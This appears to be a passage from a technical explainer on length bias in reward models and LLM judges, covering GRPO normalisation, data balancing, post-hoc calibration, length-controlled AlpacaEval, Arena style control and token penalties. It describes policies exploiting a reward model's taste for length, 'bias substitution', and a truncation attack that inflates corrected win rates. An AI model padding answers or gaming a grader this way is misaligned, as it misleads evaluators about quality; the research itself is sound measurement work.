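Training discourages each token of the long wrong answer only a quarter as strongly as each token of the short one, so wrong answers tend to get longer. Among correct answers, the same division favours short ones. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) notes that training only on correct answers therefore favours shorter responses, while training only on wrong answers favours longer ones. These effects oppose each other, so average length won't necessarily rise, but the formula most clearly predicts that wrong answers will be too long.

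Liu and colleagues tested Dr. GRPO, a corrected version of GRPO that divides by a constant instead of the answer's length. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Answers grew longer as reward rose under both versions, as expected if extra reasoning helps. Under ordinary GRPO, they kept growing after the reward gains had slowed. Dr. GRPO limited that growth and made wrong answers on five benchmarks much shorter, without reducing accuracy.

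The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the length division, because Dr. GRPO also stops dividing advantages by the standard deviation. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, which could also affect length.

PPO's published formula doesn't divide by answer length, but Liu and colleagues found that all five open-source implementations they examined do. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining code, where it does no harm because every text has the same length. Developers therefore can't assume that code labeled PPO follows the published formula, and need to check how it computes the loss.

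Correcting length bias in the loss does not correct it in the reward model. Zeng and colleagues used a loss that gives every token in a group equal weight before the advantage is applied, so the growth in answer length they saw probably wasn't caused by dividing the loss by answer length.

### Balancing the preference data

The simplest repair to a reward model is to discard training pairs until longer and shorter answers win equally often, at every size of length difference. When Singhal and colleagues tried this, the results depended on the data:

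- On WebGPT, the correlation with length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.
- On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed (0.67 to 0.62), although the data no longer favoured longer answers.
- On Stack, the correlation fell from 0.55 to −0.09 and accuracy from 70% to 61.9%. Training with this reward model still gave the best outcome. Answers averaged 148 tokens, fewer than before training, and the simulated judges preferred them to the ordinary reward model's results 57% of the time.

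*Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) argues that people's preference for longer answers, which balancing treats as an error, is often justified because some requests call for detail. The paper compares four reward models on WebGPT. The last column is the accuracy gap defined earlier, calculated here from the models' failure rates.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Failures, people chose longer | Failures, people chose shorter | Accuracy gap |
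|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% | +0.45 |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% | −0.07 |
| Length score discarded (ODIN) | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% | −0.06 |
| Length score weighted by prompt | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% | +0.16 |

After balancing, the reward model failed on 44.3% of pairs where people had chosen the longer answer, up from 19.5%. Bu and colleagues call these pairs "length-sensitive", but they sorted pairs by whether people chose the longer or shorter answer, not by whether the request needed a long one. A reward model that favours length automatically does well on these pairs, so failures there have to rise when the bias is removed. A reward model with 59% accuracy and no length preference would fail on about 41% of both groups, close to the balanced model's results.

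The three-point fall in overall accuracy is better evidence that the correction does harm, but it may overstate that harm. People's choices contain some length bias, so a reward model loses accuracy when it stops reproducing that bias.

### Separate scores for quality and length

The last two reward models in the table each produce two scores, one for quality and one for length. Training pushes the quality score towards zero correlation with length and the length score towards a strong correlation. ODIN, the earlier design, then discards the length score. Bu and colleagues keep it and add a third component, which reads only the prompt and decides how much length should count:

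$$\text{reward} = \text{quality score} + w(\text{prompt}) \times \text{length score}$$

The weight *w* can then be large for a request for a detailed explanation and small for a question with a one-line answer. This reward model had the highest accuracy of the four on WebGPT. Training with it produced answers averaging 228 tokens, compared with 261 for the ordinary reward model and 125 for the balanced one. GPT-4o preferred these answers to those from the ordinary reward model in 37% of comparisons and preferred the ordinary model's in 28%. When the balanced model was compared with the ordinary one, GPT-4o preferred the balanced model's answers in 25% of comparisons and the ordinary model's in 45%. If GPT-4o favoured longer answers, the balanced model's much shorter ones would have been at a disadvantage.

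The gain in accuracy also depended on the underlying model. When built on Llama 3-8B (63.3% against 64.5%) or Vicuna-13B (62.9% against 63.3%) instead of the original Vicuna-7B, the design was slightly less accurate than an ordinary reward model, though still more accurate than balancing or ODIN.

This approach assumes that when people consistently choose longer answers to some kind of request, they have a good reason. If labellers chose longer answers to legal questions only because the length impressed them, the prompt component would learn to reward length on those questions.

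### Calibrating scores after training

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, leave the reward model as it is and correct its scores afterwards. They treat each score as a calibrated reward plus a bias that depends only on length:

$$r(x) = r^*(x) + b(|x|)$$

The method estimates the bias for an answer using locally weighted regression. It selects the answers closest in length from a large scored set and fits a straight line to their scores against their lengths, giving the nearest lengths the most weight. The height of the line at the answer's own length is the estimated bias. Repeating this at every length traces a curve, so the bias doesn't have to grow steadily with length.

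In the earlier example, the biased reward model gave the short, padded and fuller Denver answers 5, 6 and 7 points. Suppose the curve's value is 5 at 30 tokens, the length of the short answer, and 6.5 at 120 tokens, the length of the other two. Subtracting these values from the scores leaves 0, −0.5 and +0.5, so the fuller answer now ranks first and the padded one last.

The method needs enough answers at every length and a bias that changes gradually with length. Its strongest assumption is that longer answers are, on average, no better than shorter ones. If the 120-token answers in the set really are a point better, the curve includes that point and the subtraction removes it, so the fuller Denver answer would lose credit for its extra information.

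Huang and colleagues applied the calibration method to 33 reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Scores rose by 3.11 points on average, with results ranging from a loss of 1.02 to a gain of 9.22. A fixed penalty of 0.001 per character raised scores by 2.18 points. Calibrating 300,000 answers takes 30 seconds on one processor. The models came from the August 2024 leaderboard, and newer ones may have less length bias to remove.

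*One Bias After Another* applied the calibration to five reward models, four of them recent. The average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 across answers to many different prompts, but rose from 0.10 to 0.12 among 64 answers to the same prompt. One reward model's correlation changed from +0.09 to −0.23, so the correction had created a bias towards short answers.

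Pooling different prompts can produce this result. Suppose essay requests get long answers with high scores, and factual questions get short answers with low scores. Length and score are then correlated across the whole set, even if length doesn't affect the scores of answers to the same prompt. The calibration removes the overall correlation by lowering the scores of longer answers to every prompt. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so only the correlation within each prompt matters for training.

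### Counterfactual training pairs

Ordinary preference data rarely contains the same content at two lengths, so Kim, Oh and Lee (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to generate such examples in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*. They started from 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was longer. Some of the variants they made changed an answer's length but kept its meaning, while others kept the length but changed the content, for example by removing details or substituting information.

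Suppose a reward model scores a long, vague answer A above a short, precise answer B. GPT-4o-mini condenses A to the length of B. If the reward model now scores B higher, its original choice apparently depended on length, and B and the condensed A become a new training pair with B marked as better. Kim and colleagues flagged a pair as length-biased if more than half of its variants reversed the ranking, which happened in 47% of cases. For flagged pairs, they also trained the reward model to score an original answer above a worse one of the same length.

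The method assumes that rewriting can change an answer's length without changing its content, and that a preference between answers of equal length reflects quality. A classifier checked the rewrites, but a reward model, not a person, labeled each reversed pair. The training data can therefore contain mistakes unrelated to length.

The reward models in the experiments were too weak to test this properly. On pairs where people had preferred a much shorter answer, retraining raised accuracy from 24.9% to 49.3%. This removed the preference for length but left the reward model's accuracy on those pairs no better than chance. Its average on RewardBench rose from 48.6% to 50.6%, which is also about chance.

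Even so, training with the repaired reward model produced answers 45% shorter than training with the original, and their win rate against Llama-2-7B-chat was 32.6% instead of 28.5%. These results are encouraging, but they don't show how the method would work on a reward model that can already recognise good answers.

### Current reward models and overcorrection

Developers of recent reward models have curated their training data to reduce length bias. *One Bias After Another* tested four of these models and an older one based on DeBERTa, a small language model. Each model chose between a wrong solution to a school maths problem and a correct one. The wrong solutions averaged 184 words. The correct solutions were either concise, averaging 171 words, or verbose rewrites averaging 477.

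| Reward model | Accuracy, concise correct solution | Accuracy, verbose correct solution | Verbose, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa couldn't tell correct solutions from wrong ones when they were similar in length, but it usually chose the correct one when it was much longer. Of the four newer models, which lean towards brevity as mentioned earlier, AllenAI's had the largest drop in accuracy, 25 points, and preferred the shorter, wrong solution in 44% of pairs. The paper attributes this to overcorrection during training. Some of the drop may instead come from the verbose solutions, because a fairly small model wrote them and could have made them confusing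 or introduced mistakes.

As with judges, the direction of the newer models' length bias depends on the task. On RewardBench 2, which covers a wider range of tasks, all four generally scored longer answers higher, with correlations between length and score of 0.27 to 0.47. Among answers to the same everyday request, the correlations ranged from −0.06 to +0.13.

The last column of the table shows the paper's own correction, which works inside the reward model. Before a reward model scores an answer, it represents the answer as a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists separately for verbose and concise correct solutions, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents verbosity. They then removed each answer's component along that direction before scoring. The method assumes that a single direction captures most of the bias and carries little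 information about quality.

The correction cut AllenAI's gap between concise and verbose solutions from 25 points to 6, and lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. Skywork-Llama-8B's gap shrank less, from 7.5 points to 5.5. Like the other repairs, the correction does not rule out bias substitution, in which training exploits a different flaw once length no longer raises the reward.

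Reducing the bias didn't help the newer models choose better answers in a more realistic test. Each reward model picked the best of 64 solutions to a maths problem, and the correction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. DeBERTa accounted for all of the gain, rising from 32.8% to 36.4%, and the other four models' average didn't change. Those four had almost no length bias among the 64 solutions, with correlations between −0.02 and +0.03. The penalty on verbose solutions appeared only when the researchers made the correct answer nearly three times as long.

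## How to compare models with answer length held constant

Developers can retrain a reward model to reduce its length bias. Evaluators who use a commercial model as judge usually can't change it, so they adjust its verdicts afterwards or give it answers of similar length to compare. Both methods are meant to keep answer length from affecting the result, and neither penalizes token use.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

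*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the standard adjustment. AlpacaEval's developers originally did not adjust for length, because people had shown a similar preference for longer answers. But once the benchmark had a public leaderboard, model developers could improve their rankings by making their models' answers longer. The corrected version estimates what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

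The estimate starts with a logistic regression, which predicts how likely the judge is to prefer model *m* to baseline *b* on instruction *x*:

$$P(m \text{ preferred}) = \text{logistic}\left(\Delta\theta + \phi\,\tanh\left(\frac{d_x}{s}\right) + \Delta\psi\,\gamma_x\right)$$

The logistic function is the one in the Bradley–Terry model. It turns the sum of three terms into a probability:

- The model term, Δθ, is the new model's general advantage over the baseline.
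- The length term starts from $d_x$, the difference in length between the two answers, divided by *s*, the standard deviation of that difference across the benchmark. The tanh function then flattens large differences: one standard deviation counts as 0.76, two as 0.96, and no difference counts as more than 1. The coefficient φ is the strength of the length effect.
- The instruction term allows for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. Here $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction, and Δψ is how much more strongly the new model's results depend on it than the baseline's do.

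Dubois and colleagues first estimate the difficulties from all the models together. They then fit the other coefficients for each model separately, so adding a model to the leaderboard doesn't change the earlier scores. To get the length-controlled win rate, they set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all *N* instructions:

$$\text{length-controlled win rate} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{x=1}^{N}\text{logistic}\left(\Delta\theta + \Delta\psi\,\gamma_x\right)$$

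In an invented example with three instructions, the model term is −0.3, φ is 0.8, and the standard deviation of the length difference is 150 tokens.

| Instruction | Length difference | Length term | Instruction term | Predicted win rate | With length term at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +150 tokens | +0.61 | +0.2 | 62% | 48% |
| B | +300 tokens | +0.77 | 0 | 62% | 43% |
| C | −75 tokens | −0.37 | −0.2 | 30% | 38% |
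| Average | | | | 51% | 43% |

The new model appears slightly better than the baseline before the correction and clearly worse after it. The correction raises the new model's predicted win rate on instruction C because its answer there was shorter than the baseline's.

The result still behaves like a win rate. A model compared with itself scores 50%, and swapping the two models turns a score of 43% into 57%. Most ways of dividing a score by length lose these properties.

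The method works only if a model's length relative to the baseline varies from one instruction to the next, as it normally does. If the model's answers were always about 500 tokens longer than the baseline's, the tanh would be close to 1 on every instruction. The length term would then be a constant, impossible to separate from the model term.

### Concise and verbose prompts

To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues prompted models either to be as concise as possible without omitting necessary information or to give as much detail as possible. The baseline was a November 2023 GPT-4 Turbo model with no such prompt. The judge was also a GPT-4 Turbo model.

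| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: corrected | Standard: raw | Standard: corrected | Verbose: raw | Verbose: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 23.0% | 18.3% | 23.7% | 24.6% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 21.6% | 15.8% | 30.2% | 23.2% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 18.2% | 15.7% | 25.3% | 24.4% | 30.3% |

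Changing the prompt moved GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate by 41 percentage points, but its corrected win rate by only 10. Mixtral's corrected win rate hardly moved. The correction helped the other two models less. Claude 2.1's range, for example, narrowed only from 15 points to 12. The remaining differences aren't necessarily bias, since a model told to be concise may leave out something useful.

The correction also moved the June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were a little over half as long as the baseline's, up 20 places on the leaderboard. The largest losses were among open models trained on preference data, which fits the suspicion that some of them had been exploiting the judge's length bias.

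Dubois and colleagues then compared the ranking with Chatbot Arena, a website where people question two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Correcting for length raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98, an improvement just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07, with 38 models in common). Arena did not correct its votes for length at the time, so the corrected judge came closer to people's actual preferences, including any length bias they had.

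### The truncation attack

A developer can exploit the correction by cutting a model's answers to a few characters wherever they don't clearly beat the baseline's. The truncated answers lose, and because they are all very short, the regression attributes the losses to length and fits a large length coefficient. Setting the length term to zero then removes the estimated penalty for short answers, which sharply raises the predicted win rate.

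When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% and the corrected one was 25.9%. They therefore added regularisation, a penalty on large values of φ during fitting, so that the model term explains as much of the results as it can and the length term explains only what remains. This reduced the corrected win rate for the manipulated answers to 12.2% and did not noticeably change the scores of ordinary models. The attack still more than triples the score, so it is worth publishing the raw win rate and the average length alongside the corrected figure.

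They also compared their method with two simpler ones. A length-balanced win rate is the average of two win rates, one on instructions where the model's answer is longer than the baseline's and one on instructions where it is shorter. A length-normalised win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average length difference.

| Method | Points gained by truncation | Variation across prompts | Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena |
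|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.0 | 26% | 0.94 |
| Length-controlled | 8.5 | 10% | 0.98 |
| Length-normalised | 3.6 | 15% | 0.96 |
| Length-balanced | 40.8 | 15% | 0.95 |

Balancing is very easy to exploit. Suppose 30 of a model's 805 answers are slightly longer than the baseline's and win, and the developer truncates the other 775, which lose. The raw win rate is 3.7%, but the balanced win rate is 50%, the average of 100% for the longer answers and 0% for the shorter ones. Normalising resists truncation better than the regression does, but its result is harder to interpret as a win rate.

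### Style control in Arena rankings

Chatbot Arena ranks models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to people's votes. In August 2024 LMSYS, the research group behind it, added length and formatting to that model. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes the method, called style control:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \text{logistic}\left(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k c_k\, z_k\right), \qquad z_k = \text{normalise}\left(\frac{a_k - b_k}{a_k + b_k}\right)$$

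The features are the answer's length in tokens and its counts of markdown headers, bold elements and lists. The two answers' values for feature *k* are $a_k$ and $b_k$. Each β is a model's strength after allowing for style, and each *c* is the effect of one style feature. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative, so before normalisation the 90-token gap between the short and padded Denver answers counts as 0.6, while a gap between 1,000 and 1,090 tokens counts as 0.04. AlpacaEval's formula would treat the two gaps alike.

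| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Both | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |

Length had by far the largest effect. Most of the apparent preference for lists disappeared once the regression included length, because longer answers tend to contain more lists. If normalising gives each feature a standard deviation of 1, a length coefficient of 0.249 means that an answer one standard deviation longer beats an otherwise equal one 56% of the time. That effect was large enough to change the rankings on a crowded leaderboard. After the adjustment, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

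Style control uses one length coefficient for all models, unlike AlpacaEval's regression. A developer who truncates one model's answers has less influence on the coefficient, because votes on every other model also help determine it. A model whose answers are always long is still corrected. However, a model whose extra length is useful loses as much credit as one that pads.

LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, a page that tracks the rankings, still lists the style-controlled version as the default view of the text leaderboard in October 2026. The site that runs the leaderboard is now called Arena. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, since May 2026 the leaderboards have counted votes from ordinary chats that the site converts into comparisons partway through. Those votes favoured the model on the left and models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies, so Arena's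 operators added a term for each bias to the same regression.

Arena has also tried correcting for emoji counts and emotional tone. It found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and that correcting for tone lowered the rank of models such as Grok-3.

The correction doesn't suit every kind of question. In August 2025, the *Leaderboard Changelog* of LMArena, as the site was then called, reported that style affected votes differently when models used web search to answer. The operators therefore made the uncorrected ranking the default for search while they studied the difference.

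### Applying style control to a judge

The same regression works on a judge's verdicts. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) used it for Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts with GPT-4 Turbo as judge. They asked three models to answer in as much detail as possible and compared the scores of these answers with those of the models' ordinary answers.

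| Model | Raw: ordinary | Raw: detailed | Corrected: ordinary | Corrected: detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 78.6 | 80.0 | 75.5 | 71.2 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 44.5 | 53.5 | 41.7 | 39.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 23.1 | 25.6 | 33.2 | 28.9 |

Asking for detail raised every score before the correction but lowered every score by 2 to 4 points after it. The extra detail may have made the answers worse, or the correction may have removed more than the judge's bias had added. There were no human ratings of these answers to settle the question.

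The researchers conclude that the corrected scores can't be gamed by changing length or formatting. Their experiment supports this for prompts that ask for detail, chattiness, more markdown or no markdown, but they didn't test truncation.

They also compared the benchmark's ranking with a style-controlled ranking from Chatbot Arena. Correcting the judge raised the rank correlation from 94.9% to 98.6%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same regression had then been applied to both rankings. If the regression removes credit for useful content from both, they will agree more closely without either being more accurate.

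### Length-matched reference answers

Another approach is to change the baseline's answer instead of the verdict. Hu and colleagues did this in a benchmark called AdapAlpaca. They had GPT-4 answer AlpacaEval's instructions in five 200-word length bands, from 0–200 words up to 800–1,000. The judge compares a model's answer with the reference answer from the same band. For a 250-word answer, the reference is between 200 and 400 words long, whereas the ordinary AlpacaEval baseline averages 363 words.

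This method needs no regression, so there is no length coefficient to estimate or exploit. However, the bands are so wide that the short and fuller Denver answers, at roughly 20 and 90 words, fall into the same band as a 190-word reference. Asking for a particular length can also distort the reference. A 900-word answer to the Denver question would be mostly padding and easy to beat.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It had lengthened the answers of three Tulu 2 models by 39% to 45%, and Hu and colleagues used the benchmark to measure how much of the models' higher win rate came from the added length.

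| Model size | Gain from DPO, ordinary baseline | Gain from DPO, length-matched |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 4.7 points | 3.2 points |
| 13 billion | 6.5 points | 5.1 points |
| 70 billion | 8.3 points | 7.0 points |

Most of the gain remained after matching, so the training had done more than lengthen the answers.

### What if the extra length is useful?

Like the calibration of reward models, these methods all treat the whole effect of length as unwanted. The regressions remove any advantage that longer answers have, whether it came from padding or from useful information, and judge verdicts alone can't show how much came from each.

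Hu and colleagues argue that length-controlled win rates therefore differ from people's judgments. They prompted GPT-4 for concise, detailed, and "quality-enhanced" answers, the last with the earlier prompt that asks for detail, relevance and logic. Both people and a GPT-4 judge compared these answers with GPT-4's ordinary answers and with the length-matched references.

| Answers | Judge, ordinary baseline | Judge, length-controlled | People, ordinary baseline | Judge, length-matched | People, length-matched |
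|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 16.0% | 35.2% | 10.8% | 28.4% | 29.6% |
| Detailed | 65.8% | 54.1% | 61.6% | 55.4% | 56.0% |
| Quality-enhanced | 70.2% | 49.4% | 66.7% | 57.8% | 58.9% |

People preferred the quality-enhanced answers to the ordinary baseline 66.7% of the time, but the length-controlled win rate was 49.4%, which suggests no improvement. The uncorrected judge's results were much closer to people's preferences on all three sets of answers.

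That comparison is somewhat unfair to the correction, because people were choosing between answers of different lengths, while the length-controlled figure estimates what would happen if the lengths were equal. People's choices between answers of matched length, in the last column, are a better test. Against those, the length-controlled figure is 5.6 points too high for the concise answers, 1.9 too low for the detailed ones and 9.5 too low for the quality-enhanced ones. For the quality-enhanced answers, the error is about half as large as in the original comparison, but the correction still seems to have removed credit that people thought was deserved.

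Length-matched comparisons agreed closely with human judgments here, but they don't measure how well a model decides how much to write, which is part of what makes an answer good. If a model gives a full answer where the ordinary baseline gives a thin one, it is compared with a longer reference and gets no credit for choosing to write more. Padding may also go unpenalized, because the reference can be padded too.

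The regressions can also remove a deserved penalty for padding. Lukassen and colleagues found that several current judges often rejected a better answer once it was padded. For such a judge, φ may be negative, and setting the length term to zero would restore the points that a wordy model had lost. If the judge was right to penalize the padding, the correction makes the comparison worse. Evaluators should therefore check the sign of φ before using the corrected score.

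### Overcorrection in multiple-choice scoring

Multiple-choice benchmarks show how a simple adjustment for length can overcorrect. Many of them calculate the probability that the model gives to the text of each option and take the most probable option as its answer, instead of asking the model to write one. Each option's score is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, which are all zero or negative, so longer options tend to score lower. The usual remedy for this length bias is to divide each score by the option's length.

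Suppose the question is which part of a cell produces most of its energy, and the scores (invented here) are as follows.

| Option | Tokens | Total log-probability | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitochondria (correct) | 2 | −1.2 | −0.60 |
| The endoplasmic reticulum | 6 | −3.0 | −0.50 |

The model gives the correct option a probability of 30% and the wrong one 5%. But dividing each option's log-probability by its length in tokens ranks the wrong option higher. Once "endoplasmic" has begun, the rest of the phrase is easy to predict, and those easy tokens raise the wrong option's average.

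Oostermeijer (2026) found in *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias* that dividing by length often overcorrects on real benchmarks, replacing a bias towards short options with one towards long options. The paper proposes Bayesian accuracy, which combines each option's probability with an explicit assumption about how likely answers of each length are. This method removes effects that grow in proportion to length and needs no extra model runs. It left less length bias than either the raw or the length-normalised score.

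The usual remedy for length bias is to normalise by length. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) describes dividing by the number of characters as removing the bias. But *Under the Influence* (2026), which compares the probabilities of whole sentences, warns that normalising by length replaces it with a bias that depends on how the text is split into tokens.

### Which correction to use

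The choice depends mainly on how many comparisons there are and what kind of answer the task requires.

| Comparison | Suitable method | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Many models against one baseline, with a judge | Length-controlled win rate | Truncated answers, and the sign of the length coefficient |
| Many models against each other, with votes or a judge | Bradley–Terry model with style terms | Whether style has the same effect on every kind of question |
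| Two versions of one model, or too few verdicts for a regression | Length-matched references, in narrower bands than AdapAlpaca's | Whether the references read naturally at that length |
| Multiple-choice options scored by probability | Bayesian accuracy, or both raw and normalised scores | Accuracy when the correct option is the longest, and when it is the shortest |
| Questions with checkable answers | Accuracy, with no length correction | Average length, reported separately |
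| Requests where the right amount of detail is part of the task | Expert ratings of the original answers | Whether the experts favour length themselves |

None of these corrections counts hidden reasoning or rewards a model for being brief. Two models with the same corrected win rate tie even if one writes four times as much, so a comparison meant to reflect cost needs a separate penalty for tokens.

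## Why token charges need an independent measure of quality

Choosing the size of a token penalty is harder than subtracting it from a judge's score, because the right size depends on how much extra credit the judge already gives for length. The judge's scores alone are not enough to measure this credit, since longer answers may also be better.

### What judge scores alone can show

Suppose that a judge's score for answer *i* has three parts:

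$$S_i = q_i + b\,\ell_i + e_i$$

Here $q_i$ is the answer's true quality, $\ell_i$ is its length in hundreds of tokens, *b* is the length bias in points per 100 tokens, and $e_i$ is random error unrelated to length. Regressing the scores on length gives

$$\text{slope} = b + \frac{\text{Cov}(q, \ell)}{\text{Var}(\ell)}$$

The second term is the amount by which true quality rises with length. If the judge adds 0.4 points per 100 tokens and quality really rises by 0.3, the slope is 0.7. But many other combinations give the same slope:

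| Length bias (per 100 tokens) | True quality gain | Slope of judge's scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.7 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The right correction ranges from zero to 0.9 points, and an evaluator who has only the judge's scores can't tell which row applies. Collecting more scores wouldn't help, because it would only measure the 0.7 more precisely.

Here are three invented answers graded by the judge with a bias of 0.4.

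| Answer | Tokens | True quality | Judge's score | Minus 0.7 per 100 tokens | Minus 0.4 per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 200 | 6.0 | 6.8 | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| Fuller | 400 | 6.6 | 8.2 | 5.4 | 6.6 |
| Padded | 400 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 6.0 |

Subtracting the whole slope makes the fuller answer tie with the short one, so a real improvement gets no credit. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) warns of a similar loss in pairwise judging, where a correction that turns moderate quality differences into ties can hide progress.

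Labels from a quality oracle solve the problem. If the oracle's label is $y_i = q_i + u_i$, where $u_i$ is the oracle's own error, then

$$S_i - y_i = b\,\ell_i + e_i - u_i$$

True quality cancels out of this difference, so regressing the difference on length gives 0.4 whether or not longer answers are better, provided that the oracle's errors are unrelated to length. This is why the regression of judge–human gaps described earlier works.

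Estimating the bias doesn't take many labels. Suppose the differences scatter around the line by about 1 point and the answers' lengths have a standard deviation of 150 tokens. Then an oracle sample of 50 answers estimates the bias to within about 0.18 points per 100 tokens, and 250 answers estimate it to within about 0.08.

Any charge for tokens is added to this correction. Someone willing to give up 0.1 points of quality to save 100 tokens should subtract 0.5 points per 100 tokens from this judge's scores, 0.4 to remove the bias and 0.1 as the charge. If they subtracted only 0.1, 100 tokens of padding would still raise a score by 0.3 points.

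### A multiplier has the same problem

A token-cost multiplier applied to the biased score doesn't avoid this. Here are the same three answers, with the judge's score falling by a fixed percentage for every 100 tokens.

| Answer | Judge's score | 5% per 100 tokens | 7% per 100 tokens | 10% per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 6.8 | 6.14 | 5.88 | 5.51 |
| Fuller | 8.2 | 6.68 | 6.13 | 5.38 |
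| Padded | 7.6 | 6.19 | 5.69 | 4.99 |

With a 5% multiplier, the padded answer still beats the short one, and by 10% the short answer beats the fuller one. A 7% multiplier gives results close to subtracting 0.1 points per 100 tokens from true quality, which would give 5.8, 6.2 and 5.6. But only someone who knew the true quality could have picked 7%. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a subtraction, so the unknown bias enters the calculation in the same way as before.

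### More comparisons don't help

The same limit applies to judges that compare pairs of answers, as Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* They start from the Bradley–Terry model with a term for length or elaboration, where each answer has its own quality $\theta_i$ and length $x_i$, and *c* is the judge's bias. For any number δ, the following change leaves every predicted verdict the same:

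$$\theta_i' = \theta_i + \delta x_i, \qquad c' = c - \delta$$

Raising the assumed quality of longer answers and lowering the assumed bias by the same amount explains the verdicts equally well. Tests on 48 sets of real verdicts confirmed this. Changing the assumed bias made no difference to how well the model fitted the data, even with 26 times as many comparisons.

Statistical software will still report a figure for the bias, but it needs a prior (an assumption made before seeing the data) to do so. The usual prior treats quality and length as unrelated. The regression behind length-controlled win rates similarly assumes that a model's advantage over the baseline doesn't vary with the length of its answers.

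The correction works when that assumption is true. In a controlled test, Xu and colleagues built answers from true and false statements and randomly added empty elaboration to some of them. Each judge had to identify the five fully correct answers out of 30. The correction raised the share of correct answers found by five inexpensive judges by 20 to 32 percentage points. It made no difference for most of the stronger judges, because they had already found all five.

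On real summaries with human ratings, where longer summaries tended to be better, the correction lowered the share of top summaries found from 52% to 43%. It also did slight harm on Nectar, a set of answers ranked by GPT-4, where the share fell from 58% to 52%. GPT-4 tends to rank detailed answers higher, so some of this apparent harm may come from length bias in the ranking used as ground truth.

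A few trusted labels can show whether to apply the correction. Xu and colleagues applied it only if the corrected ranking agreed with a small set of labelled pairs at least as well as the uncorrected one did. In 6,000 trials at each sample size of ten or more pairs, this rule never applied the correction where it would do harm. Those trials reused 60 sets of answers, so the true error rate could be as high as 6%. The rule also often failed to apply the correction where it was appropriate, applying it in 34% of those cases with ten labelled pairs and 59% with 40.

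### Whether longer answers are better depends on the task

The true quality gain measured on one task may be wrong for another. In factual writing, for example, extra length can lower one measure of quality while raising another.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, at lengths from 100 to 500 words. They measured factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that are true. Between 100 and 500 words, it fell from 94.5% to 90.5% in the biographies, but only from 98.1% to 96.9% in the descriptions. They call this decline "length bias", though it is a property of the answers, not of a grader.

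They tested three explanations:

- **Early mistakes lead to later ones.** The researchers put an error in the first sentence and let the model continue. Precision in the rest of the biography hardly changed (91.2%, against 90.8% without the error).
- **A long preceding text makes the model less accurate.** A 200-word section on a person's career was about equally accurate after 100 words of other text and after 400.
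- **The model runs out of facts it knows well.** Precision was 2.3 to 2.9 points higher when 400 words covered two topics than when they covered one. This supports the third explanation, since a second topic gives the model more familiar facts to draw on.

Lower precision doesn't necessarily make the longer biography worse. If claims are spread evenly over the text, about 89.5% of those in the extra 400 words are true. An oracle that measures precision would score the short biography higher, while one that counts true claims would score the long one higher. If false claims count against an answer, the long biography still scores higher unless a false claim does more than 8.5 times as much harm as a true claim does good. A false claim may well do that much harm in medical advice, but probably not in a list of an actor's films. So an evaluator has to decide what the oracle should measure before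 using it to set a token charge.

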